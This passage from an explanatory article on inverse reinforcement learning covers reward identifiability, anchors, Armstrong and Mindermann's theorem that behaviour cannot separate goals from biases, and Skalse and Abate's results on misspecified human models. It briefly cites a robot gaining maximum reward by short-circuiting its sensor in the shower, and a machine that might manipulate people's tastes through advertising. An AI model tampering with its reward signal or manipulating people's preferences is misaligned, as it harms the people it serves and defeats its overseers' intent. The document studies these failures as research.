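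Rewards inferred from a single environment did worse than plain copying, even though rewards are supposed to have the advantage of carrying over to new settings. Choosing environments by gain helped considerably on the uneven lists but hardly at all on the even ones. The list mattered more than the method, since taking turns on an even list beat every method on an uneven one.

The savings were larger in a set of 100 small mazes. When the learner chose the mazes itself, without a warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it visited them in turn. It often chose mazes with no solution. If walls cut off all the goals but leave room to move, the simulated person wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than another. The version with a warm-up has a proven guarantee, but it did worse in most of these tests. Villin and colleagues have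 so far tried the method only on small environments that a computer can solve exactly.

They also extend the guarantee to a person who is slightly suboptimal. Suppose that the person's behaviour is optimal for a reward close to the true one, and that this behaviour loses at most ε_mis in any listed environment. The machine's loss is then at most a constant times

gain × (estimation error)² + ε_mis

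The first term shrinks with more demonstrations, but ε_mis stays, so the machine ends up roughly as good as the person it learned from. The same result covers a learner that misjudges how noisy the person is. ε_mis then grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error makes it up to four times as large as a 10% error does. But a single nearby reward has to explain the person's behaviour in every environment, which rules out someone who gives in to temptation only in kitchens that smell of biscuits.

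### Anchors in place of a second environment

Economists often replace the second environment with an assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a general version of the anchor, the action whose reward the observer takes as known. Instead of a single action, the observer picks a policy μ and assumes that they know its average immediate reward in every state:

Σ μ(x | s) R(s, x) = g(s), with the sum taken over all actions x

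The function g is often 0 everywhere. In that case, if μ always picks the same action, the condition is the ordinary anchor, which sets the reward of one action, such as going without food, to 0. If μ picks all actions with equal probability, the rewards in each state must add up to 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that any condition of this form singles out exactly one reward. Such a condition fixes the zero point in each state but not the unit of measurement, so an unknown β remains unknown.

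The choice of anchor makes no difference in the original kitchen, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. In the kitchen with three options, the biscuit is worth 1 more than going without, and waiting is worth 1.8 more than going without. If the rewards in each state must add up to 0, the meal gets a reward of 0, because eating is the only action at the table. The decision to wait gets 0.87, the biscuit 0.07 and going without −0.93. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but a machine that optimises it will wait for the meal even if the meal takes twenty steps to arrive, because the reward is for deciding to wait and not for eating.

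An anchor can also come from data, such as a separate survey that records how satisfied similar diners were, in units of the reward. The observer can then let μ be the diners' policy and set g to their average satisfaction in each state. The anchor is then measured instead of set by convention, provided that the surveyed diners share the person's reward and behave the same way.

### Real people

A robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface between demonstrations. Researchers cannot rearrange a person's life in this way, and few people would agree to major changes at home so that a machine could learn from their behaviour. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person while the world changes around them. This is more realistic, but the observer does not control the changes, which may be too small or too similar to separate the candidate rewards.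 Danish car buyers, for instance, faced a tax that hardly varied.

All of these methods also assume that the person wants the same things in every environment. Suppose the two-step kitchen is slow because it is busy at lunchtime, when the person is hungrier and a meal is worth 2.2 instead of 2. The log-odds of waiting there are then 0.81 × 2.2 − 1 = 0.78 instead of 0.62. An observer who doesn't know the person is hungrier solves the two equations and gets b = 0.2 and a = −0.62. Because of a 10% change in the value of a meal, the observer wrongly concludes that the person dislikes biscuits.

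If the second kitchen takes twenty steps, the same change in hunger causes only a small error, and the observer gets a = 0.97 and b = 1.97. Very different environments therefore make the calculation more robust. But people's wants probably also differ most between such environments, since a person who has to wait twenty steps for lunch may feel differently about food.

A third environment lets the observer check the result. Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the observer cannot tell from the first two kitchens that a = −0.62 is wrong. If that solution were right, the person would wait 66% of the time in a twenty-step kitchen, whereas someone with the usual reward of (1, 2) waits 32% of the time. When no single reward fits all three kitchens, the observer knows that an assumption has failed, but not whether the person's wants changed, their beliefs were wrong or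 their mistakes took a different form from the one assumed.

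## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

All the methods so far assume that the person acts perfectly, or errs at random in a known way. But real people put things off, give in to temptation and overrate their chances, and these errors follow patterns. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

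### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. The person's behaviour is the planner applied to the reward:

π = p(R)

The observer knows π and wants R. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if its planner, given its reward, produces exactly that behaviour.

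Suppose a person always takes the biscuit, though they could also wait for the meal or go without. Three very different pairs are compatible with this:

- **A short-sighted planner with (1, 2).** The person prefers the meal but looks only at the next step, where the biscuit brings 1 and waiting brings nothing.
- **A rational planner with (2, 1).** The person prefers the biscuit, which is worth 2, while waiting is worth 0.9.
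- **An anti-rational planner with (−2, −1).** The person hates all food, biscuits most of all, and always picks the worst option.

To serve this person, a machine has to pick one of the rewards. The table shows how much it loses if another one is true.

| Reward the machine adopts | What it does | Loss if (1, 2) is true | Loss if (2, 1) is true | Loss if (−2, −1) is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | waits for the meal | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
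| (2, 1) | takes the biscuit | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | goes without | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |

Most people would rightly dismiss the anti-rational reading at once, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people. The behaviour cannot rule that reading out, because all three pairs predict the same behaviour.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem holds that for every policy π and every reward R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, though it can rule out some planners. For example, someone who takes biscuits cannot have a planner that chooses to wait under every reward.

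A machine that cannot narrow down the reward might still look for a policy that is tolerable under every reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how well this can work for a machine with a faulty reward signal. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Without any information about how its signal can go wrong, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same result to human behaviour, treating it as a corrupted version of what a perfect planner would do.

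Whatever policy the machine chooses, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The proof pairs each reward R with its negative:

1. The machine's regret under R is max J − J(π), where J is the value under R.
2. Under −R, the best policy is the one that is worst under R, so the machine's regret is J(π) − min J.
3. These two regrets add up to max J − min J, whatever π is. At least one of them must therefore be half of that gap or more.
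4. Take the reward with the largest gap. Both it and its negative fit the person's behaviour, so the machine cannot know which one it faces.

Suppose the kitchen offers only the biscuit and the meal, and that a and b lie between −1 and 1. The gap is largest when one is −1 and the other is 1, which makes it 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A machine that always takes the biscuit could lose the full 1.9, and so could one that always waits. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to half that, 0.95, in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

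This theorem bounds the worst case. If a machine assigns a very low probability to people hating food, that possibility adds little to its expected loss, but the machine cannot have learned that probability from behaviour alone. A NIPS 2018 reviewer of an earlier draft found little new in the theorem, given Everitt and colleagues' result, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more weight on their argument about simplicity.

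### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Theorems like this one usually matter less in practice, because people prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but people dismiss a rule that gives 317 as the next number. This preference, known as Occam's razor, might also rule out strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, written in a chosen programming language, that outputs a description of a thing.

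They show that three useless pairs are always among the simplest:

- **The indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** The person wants nothing and just happens to behave as they do. A machine that accepts this has no reason to do one thing rather than another.
- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does.** This is Lazzati and Metelli's average reward for perfect behaviour, with 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the alternatives, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. Every bias becomes a goal, so a machine that picks the best-rewarded action in each state copies the person, mistakes included.
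- **The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** The person dislikes everything they do and always picks the action they dislike most. A machine that follows this reward avoids whatever the person would have done.

These pairs are simple because each can be produced by adding a few instructions to the shortest program that outputs the simplest compatible pair. For the indifferent pair, the added instructions apply the simplest pair's planner to its reward, which gives π, then build the indifferent planner from π and set the reward to zero. These instructions have a fixed length of at most c, however complicated the person is, so the shortest program for the indifferent pair is at most c longer than the one for the simplest pair. The same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

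Every compatible pair (p, R) also has a compatible opposite (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that, given any reward, behaves as p would given the negative of that reward. The two pairs produce the same behaviour because the minus signs cancel, and their lengths differ by at most c. If the person in the kitchen is short-sighted and has the reward (1, 2), the opposite pair has the reward (−1, −2), under which going hungry is the best policy. Even an observer who has found the right pair has no evidence from behaviour against its opposite.

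Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting computing time as well as length would not rule out the useless pairs. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slow, since its planner has to work out what the person would do once for every action it compares, but a slightly more sophisticated greedy planner can detect this kind of reward and take a short cut. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still allows the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting that of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs, but an observer could get round this by using the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

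### Theorem, assumption and conjecture

The bounds on length are theorems, but they hold only for languages in which the extra instructions are no longer than c. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by requiring a "reasonable" language, one whose c is small enough to seem acceptable. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", but the extra instructions are little more than a few minus signs and a loop that finds the largest number, so c should be small in any ordinary programming language.

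The size of c matters a great deal because the usual way of turning length into probability halves the probability for each additional bit. If c is 10, the theorem allows the sensible pair to be ten bits shorter than its opposite, in which case the observer would favour it by about a thousand to one. But it also allows the opposite pair to be shorter. The conference reviewer made a related complaint about the earlier draft, which gave no upper limit for its constant. Still, it seems unwise to count on a large difference, because a program that finds the smallest number is as short as one that finds the largest.

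Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They offer this as a conjecture and give three reasons:

- **Biases are intricate.** In one experiment, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. It is not enough for the pair to include this bias, called anchoring. It also has to specify how strong the bias is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
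- **Judgements about rationality vary.** Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about the right answer to Allais's paradox. A pair that counts as sensible therefore contains information about who is judging.
- **Nobody has found a simple method.** People have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without producing a short, explicit rule for getting from behaviour to goals.

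The gap in this argument is that the person's behaviour is complex too, so the sensible pair may be complex without being more complex than the policy. If the behaviour comes from goals and biases, the shortest way to describe it may be to describe those goals and biases and then combine them. The useless pairs contain the whole policy, so their descriptions would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair's, not much shorter.

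The point about varying judgements is meant to fill this gap, because it suggests that the sensible pair contains information that is not in the policy. But a program that generates the policy from goals and biases would already contain that information and could print it with almost no added length. The long failure to find a simple method is only weak evidence that no such program is short, since physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide in physics. The conjecture is therefore open. If it is false, a preference for simplicity might favour the sensible pair, but only by the few bits that c allows.

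### Why more kitchens do not help

Amin and Singh proposed reducing ambiguity by watching the person in more environments, which can still rule out particular pairs of planner and reward. Suppose the kitchen starts serving the meal at once. A short-sighted person with rewards (1, 2) for the biscuit and the meal now takes the meal, while a rational person with (2, 1) still takes the biscuit. If the person takes the meal, the observer can rule out the rational planner with (2, 1).

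But other rational planners still fit the behaviour. Suppose the person's rewards are (1, 2) and a step of waiting has a reward of −1. Waiting for the meal is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so a rational person takes the biscuit when there is a wait and the meal when there is none. Either this person hates waiting, and the machine should take the biscuit, or they are short-sighted, and the machine should wait for the meal. Another kitchen may distinguish these two pairs, but no kitchen can distinguish a pair from its opposite, because the two behave identically everywhere.

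When the observer knows the planner, the person's behaviour in each new kitchen adds another constraint on the same unknown reward. But if the observer doesn't know the planner, they can explain any new behaviour by changing the planner and keeping the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a new environment adds no information, because it is only a further set of states and the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them.

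The same ambiguity arises when a machine influences the behaviour it learns from. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the machine can describe them either as rational shoppers who want the product whenever they have seen the advertisement, or as people with stable tastes that the advertisement has overridden. Both descriptions fit the sales figures. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that assigns even a small probability to the first description may choose to override people's tastes if the new ones are easy enough to satisfy.

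They compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an additional assumption. In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the behaviour is under each reward:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), with the sum taken over all planners p

This has no defined value until the observer assigns each planner a prior probability, P(p). Behaviour can't supply that prior, because it is only evidence about a planner and a reward together. The comparison with Hume is a little loose, since what a person wants is arguably a fact about their mind and not a claim about what ought to happen. It fits mistakes better, because calling the choice of the biscuit a mistake means judging that the person should have waited, by a standard that the observer supplies.

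### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" of what the person wants, not the exact reward. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers even this wide open.

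Christiano argues that a more accurate model is better for prediction, but that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person's behaviour, including the mistakes. A model could correctly predict that the person will take the biscuit every time without revealing whether the machine should take it too. To do better than the person, the machine must keep some parts of the behaviour and discard others, and predictive accuracy doesn't determine which. He therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair".

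He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company, because he thinks describing how people fall short of rationality is probably no easier than describing all of human behaviour. Future research on the mind could prove him wrong, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. In that case, there would be no single R* to recover from the person's behaviour.

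### How people manage it

People nevertheless often work out each other's goals. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out that people can do this even when an action fails, which is how they know when to help. Someone who sees a man pulling at a door marked "push" concludes that he wants to get in, not that he enjoys pulling at doors. The researchers' program makes similar inferences, assuming a particular kind of planner that plans, acts and then plans again.

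Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to human observers, so they conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between two planner-reward pairs with the same policy. No observation can confirm such an assumption, so Armstrong regards it as part of the definition of a person's reward, not a means of discovering it.

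When people agree about each other's goals, this shows that they share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. Predicting each other well does not show this either, because a good prediction supports a whole pair, made up of a person's goals and the way they pursue them, and the opposite pair predicts just as well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with ascribing goals to people in order to satisfy them.

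**Stated regret** is one candidate for a normative assumption. If the person takes the biscuit and then says "I wish I'd waited", this suggests a short-sighted planner with the reward (1, 2). But the remark is also behaviour, so it is part of the policy that the planner has to produce.

Armstrong shows that the remark settles little by itself. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If stated regret is accurate, they prefer the sword. But they could still be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, tries to lie about it, and fails. Armstrong then lets the person act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they repeatedly try to get it and then say that they are pleased, a preference for simplicity favours the rational planner. Assuming that stated regret is accurate therefore helps, partly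 because it makes simplicity useful.

However, whether stated regret is accurate depends on the situation. For example, people say they are delighted with a present that disappoints them when the relative who gave it is in the room. The observer therefore needs rules about when to believe expressions of regret, and these rules bring back much of the complexity that the assumption was supposed to remove.

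**Asking people directly** leads to the same difficulty. In a second essay with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a machine to recognise lies and biased answers from labelled examples, but the people who provide the labels may also be lying or biased. He imagines a learning algorithm that takes in a huge number of statements about values, along with statements about how far to trust them, and expects the result to be useful but to fail badly in unusual cases. Training a language model on human writing is fairly close to this procedure, so such a model probably absorbs many of the assumptions that people share. This would make its judgements more human, but where people disagree it would still have to favour some of them over others.

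Armstrong's discussion of anchoring shows how much these shared judgements depend on context. Nearly everyone calls it a bias when people offer more for a product after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one. If they offer more after a compliment from the seller than after an insult, Armstrong places this somewhere between a bias and a reasonable response. If the whole exchange is broadcast to the world, he considers it perfectly rational to refuse to reward an insult. In each case something other than the product changes the offer, and we call its influence a bias only if we think it shouldn't matter to the person.

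A reader of the essay made the same point about money pumps, which are sequences of trades that make a person with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. Economists use them to demonstrate irrationality, but a person who enjoys the trades is just paying for entertainment. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that people don't care about trading for its own sake.

**Evidence from the brain** could distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She calls, matching his bet so that the cards decide who wins. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. These opposite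 goals both lead her to call. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad.

This works only if the observer knows which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and it may fail even then. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, and then press another. The switch may have forced the machine to act against its goal, freed it to pursue its goal, or changed the goal, and an observer can't tell which from the program.

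Neuroscientists have a more specific candidate, the signal from which the brain learns. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* considers whether AI systems should take this signal as their target. Food and company are naturally rewarding, while people have to learn to value books and ice cream. A life rich in natural rewards could be good in many ways, and it would probably include learning and achievement. However, the brain appears to use several learning systems, which may have different reward functions, and it may have no reward function in the technical sense. On one view, directly stimulating the brain would also produce a life full of reward, which many philosophers would not call a good life. So even if researchers could measure the signal, it might not be what the person wants.

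**Limits on bias** would exclude the strangest planners without any further evidence about the person. A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes giving each planner a score, the average reward it earns when the reward function is chosen at random, and treating planners with higher scores as more probable. In the kitchen with two options, if a and b are drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, the scores are as follows:

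| Planner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Rational | 0.32 |
| Short-sighted (greedy) | 0.25 |
| Indifferent (always takes the biscuit) | 0 |
| Anti-rational | −0.32 |

This counts strongly against the indifferent and anti-rational planners if the observer gives the score enough weight. It does much less to separate the short-sighted planner from the rational one, which is the choice that matters most in practice, and it slightly favours treating the biscuit as a real preference. The short-sighted planner is also the greedy planner, so the score does not rule out the pair that treats every bias as a goal.

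The comment calls this an evolutionary prior, because planners that work well are more likely to exist. But evolution selected people for having descendants, and Armstrong and Mindermann, objecting to a related proposal, argue that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

Readers of Armstrong's essay about the machine with the buttons disagreed with him about how many assumptions an observer needs. One argued that testing rewards against a few everyday examples is enough to discard vast numbers of absurd ones. That morning, for example, he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Armstrong agreed that absurd rewards are easy to discard one at a time, but replied that many others would remain, and that by the time someone had excluded them all, they would have written the right reward by hand. The reader pointed out that each test excludes a large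 class of rewards, not just one. Neither could prove his case, because nobody had written down a complete list of tests. Armstrong does not regard the problem as hopeless and has since worked on stating the assumptions explicitly.

### Values that serve other values

All of this assumes that a single function R describes what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the broader practice of defining values by preferences as dominant in alignment research, even where researchers only assume it by using words like "reward". According to de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a single utility function leaves out important information about which values serve which others.

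De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who dislikes being vaccinated but gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. He defines the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −10, and the vaccine lowers Miriam's risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, entirely because it makes the flu less likely. An observer who sees only her choice might give vaccination itself a reward of 1.5. If the flu then died out, a machine with that reward would keep arranging vaccinations for her.

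A reward function can avoid this error if it attaches the −10 to the flu and the observer's model of the environment includes what the vaccine does. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools for this. His criticism applies to methods that attach the reward to whatever the person chose, as an observer in the kitchen might if they rewarded the decision to wait instead of the meal.

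He is much more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann because he thinks values are linked in ways that make them predictable. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, since a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone cares about. A machine could use the same reasoning to infer that people want to avoid disasters that have never happened. The theorem still applies to this reasoning because the reasoning assumes that people are rational both in how they derive some values from others and in how they act. A person who wants to stay healthy but refuses every vaccination may be afraid of needles, and the observer still has to decide whether that fear is a mistake or part of what the person values.

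## How small errors in the assumed model mislead the inference

The observer has to assume a model of human behaviour, and that model will almost always be at least slightly wrong. This is manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, because better psychology will then gradually improve the inferences. But if a small error can produce a badly wrong reward, even an excellent model may not be enough.

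### Data from one model, interpretation by another

Skalse and Abate test robustness with two behavioural models. The person really acts according to g, so someone with the reward R\* produces the policy g(R\*). The observer assumes f instead, and looks for a reward R_h that would have produced the same policy under f:

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

The assumed model f is robust to g if every R_h that solves this equation is close enough to R\*, whatever R\* is. "Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies, that they order policies the same way, or that the STARC distance between them is at most ε. The model f must also give close enough rewards when the person does behave as f describes. Finally, f must be able to produce every policy the person might follow from some reward, because otherwise the observer has no reward to return. The observer has unlimited data, so any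 error comes from the model.

A model fails this test if it would lead the observer to misjudge even one possible true reward. Failing means that the observer has no guarantee of judging the reward correctly, not that the observer will usually be wrong.

If "close enough" means belonging to the same class of rewards, a model f that is reliable when correct passes the test if and only if the person acts as f predicts for some reward in the same class as their own. For example, a person with β = 2 and rewards (1, 2) for the biscuit and the meal acts as the model with β = 1 predicts for rewards (2, 4). Both pairs of rewards order all policies the same way.

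### What the standard models tolerate

The optimality model makes no allowance for error, because its observer regards every action as optimal. Each set of optimal policies therefore corresponds to exactly one pattern of behaviour, and any change in the pattern leads the observer to infer a different set. If a person with (1, 2) takes the biscuit once in a hundred visits, the observer concludes that the biscuit and waiting are equally good.

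The Boltzmann model does much better. Skalse and Abate prove that it gives the correct policy ordering when β is the only thing wrong. This holds even if the true β depends on the person's reward, so that people with more at stake are more careful. But this is the only kind of error that is guaranteed to leave the whole ordering correct.

The observer can still infer the right optimal policies under a much wider range of errors, as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. Suppose a person with (1, 2), who can also go without food, waits 50% of the time, takes the biscuit 30% of the time and goes without 20% of the time. No value of β produces these percentages. An observer who assumes β = 1 and sets the value of going without at 0 concludes that waiting is worth log(50/20) = 0.92 and the biscuit log(30/20) = 0.41. The observer correctly ranks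 waiting highest, but values the biscuit below a coin toss between waiting and going without, which comes to 0.46, although the person prefers the biscuit.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) sums up Skalse and Abate's work as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward. That is fair if "incorrect" covers any difference in the policy ordering, but some differences matter very little. For example, choosing the coin toss over the biscuit leaves this person only 0.1 worse off.

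A person who follows the causal entropy model can violate the condition about the best action. If the biscuit in the kitchen with two equally good dishes is now worth 2, taking it is better than waiting. But with α = 1, having a choice still raises the value of waiting to 2.42, so the person waits 60% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will wrongly conclude that the machine should wait.

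The causal entropy model still gives the correct ordering if α is wrong, but not under any other error. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors under which it preserves the optimal policies. They place its robustness between that of the other two models.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a similar ordering of policies, as they had expected it would in 2023. However small the error, the observer cannot be sure of a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, and they would get a distance of 0.5 by assuming that the person is indifferent to everything. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference, and for any model in which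 potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

Potential shaping moves reward between the present and the future, and its effects cancel out only at the discount factor used to calculate it. At any other discount factor, each unit of reward moved slightly raises or lowers the total. Behaviour in a single environment doesn't limit how much reward the observer can move, so these small changes can add up to more than the rest of the reward.

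Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 waits 69% of the time, and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer then accepts any pair that satisfies

0.91b − a = 0.8

At the person's real discount factor, such a pair makes waiting better than the biscuit by

0.9b − a = 0.8 − 0.01b

If b = 2, the difference is 0.78 instead of 0.8, which is harmless. But the pair (90.2, 100) also fits the observations, and it makes the biscuit better than waiting by 0.2. If the observer's error is only 0.001, b has to exceed 800 to reverse the preference. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, so some pair is always large enough to reverse it.

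Limiting the possible rewards would solve the problem here. If the observer knows that b lies between −10 and 10, an assumed discount factor of 0.91 gives a difference between 0.7 and 0.9, so waiting is still better. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results. For example, if only one step in the environment can earn a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal. But they warn that the restriction must not exclude the true reward. They also point out that a restriction can be useful even when it isn't certain to include the true reward. If R\* has a 95% chance of belonging to a set of simple rewards, and the observer always picks a reward from that set when one fits, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability.

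### The discount factor in two kitchens

Observing the person in a second kitchen can limit the rewards without such prior knowledge, but a wrong discount factor still distorts the result. In the one-step and two-step kitchens, the person waits 69% and 65% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.8 and 0.62. If the observer knows that β = 1 and that waiting itself has no reward, the two equations for an assumed discount factor g are

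gb − a = 0.8

g²b − a = 0.62

and their solution is b = 0.18 / (g(1 − g)) and a = 0.18 / (1 − g) − 0.8. The table shows the results for four discount factors, along with the longest wait that a machine would accept if it used the same discount factor for its own decisions.

| Assumed discount factor | Biscuit (a) | Meal (b) | b/a | Longest wait for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 3.79 | 1.35 | 5 steps |
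| 0.9 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 steps |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.41 | 3.5 | 7 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.13 | 11 | 10 steps |

The extra step lowers the log-odds by 0.18. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 believes that the meal loses a fifth of its value with each step, so a fairly small meal is enough to explain this drop. Waiting one step for that meal is worth only 0.9. Since waiting has to be worth 0.8 more than the biscuit, the observer infers that the biscuit is worth 0.1. An observer who assumes a discount factor below 0.775 concludes that the person dislikes biscuits.

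The error in the machine's behaviour is smaller than the error in the ratio b/a. With an assumed discount factor of 0.8, the inferred ratio is more than five times too high, but the machine waits at most ten steps where the person would wait six. Waiting ten steps reduces the person's discounted reward by 1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 0.3. The machine's low discount factor partly offsets the inflated value it assigns to the meal. If somebody later corrects the discount factor to 0.9 without inferring the reward again, the machine will wait up to 22 steps, and the loss will rise to 0.8. Combining a reward from one source with a discount factor from another is therefore risky.

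All four rows fit the observations perfectly, but a third kitchen can again reveal the mistake. If the meal takes twenty steps, an observer who assumes 0.8 expects the person to wait 48% of the time instead of 32%. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so errors of this size are realistic.

### Slightly wrong transition probabilities

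Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an observer who is wrong about where actions lead. The reason is similar, but the problem comes from redistribution over next states instead of potential shaping.

Suppose the kitchen serves soup or pasta with equal probability, but the observer believes the chance of soup is 51%. The observer has worked out from the person's behaviour that a meal is worth 2 on average. A reward of 2 for either dish fits, but so does a reward of 100 for soup and −100 for pasta, because 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2. With the real probabilities, the second reward averages 0, so there is no point in waiting.

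In Skalse and Abate's example, a robot moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. One reward gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If each reward gives every leftward move the negative of its value for the matching rightward move, no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish the two rewards. On a grid where the robot always goes where it intends, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

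Few observers would infer rewards of 100 for soup and −100 for pasta when 2 for both also fits the behaviour. An algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards would avoid the worst cases, but its answer would depend partly on that bias. Luca Viano and four colleagues addressed the problem more directly in 2021 with an algorithm designed to reduce the errors caused by wrong transition probabilities.

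### People who are nearly indifferent

An observer may also have the right discount factor and environment but be slightly wrong about the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to every small change in the policy if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Otherwise, a small change could make one person look like another with a very different reward.

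No continuous model meets this condition. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and causal entropy models. Even an arbitrarily small change in the policy can bring the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards arbitrarily close to 1, the distance between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

Two people can behave almost identically yet rank all policies in opposite orders. In a kitchen that offers only the biscuit and the meal, one person might wait 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%. With β = 1, waiting is then better by log(50.5/49.5) = 0.02 for the first person and worse by 0.02 for the second. An observer would need to see about 38,000 of the first person's choices to be 95% confident that this person prefers waiting.

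People who are nearly indifferent lose little in absolute terms when a machine gets their preferences backwards. If the machine confuses these two people, it loses 0.02 per choice, a fortieth of what is at stake for the person with (1, 2). The STARC distance is still at its maximum for this mistake, because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

However, small losses add up in long tasks. A machine that loses 0.02 at every step loses up to 0.2 in total with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 2 with a discount factor of 0.99. The figure of 0.02 also depends on knowing β. If β is really 0.01, someone who waits 50.5% of the time prefers waiting by 2, so the loss from a mistake is a hundred times larger. A patient who chooses almost at random between two treatments may think they are equally good, or may not know which one will save their life.

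Excluding small rewards does not remove the problem, as Skalse and Abate show. The rewards (9, 10.02) and (9, 9.98) are both large, but waiting is better by 0.018 under the first and worse by the same amount under the second. Requiring a minimum difference between the options would help. If the observer knows that β = 1 and that the person prefers one option by at least 0.2, the person will wait either at least 55% of the time or at most 45%. An error of one percentage point in the policy then can't reverse the inferred preference.

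### A more favourable bound

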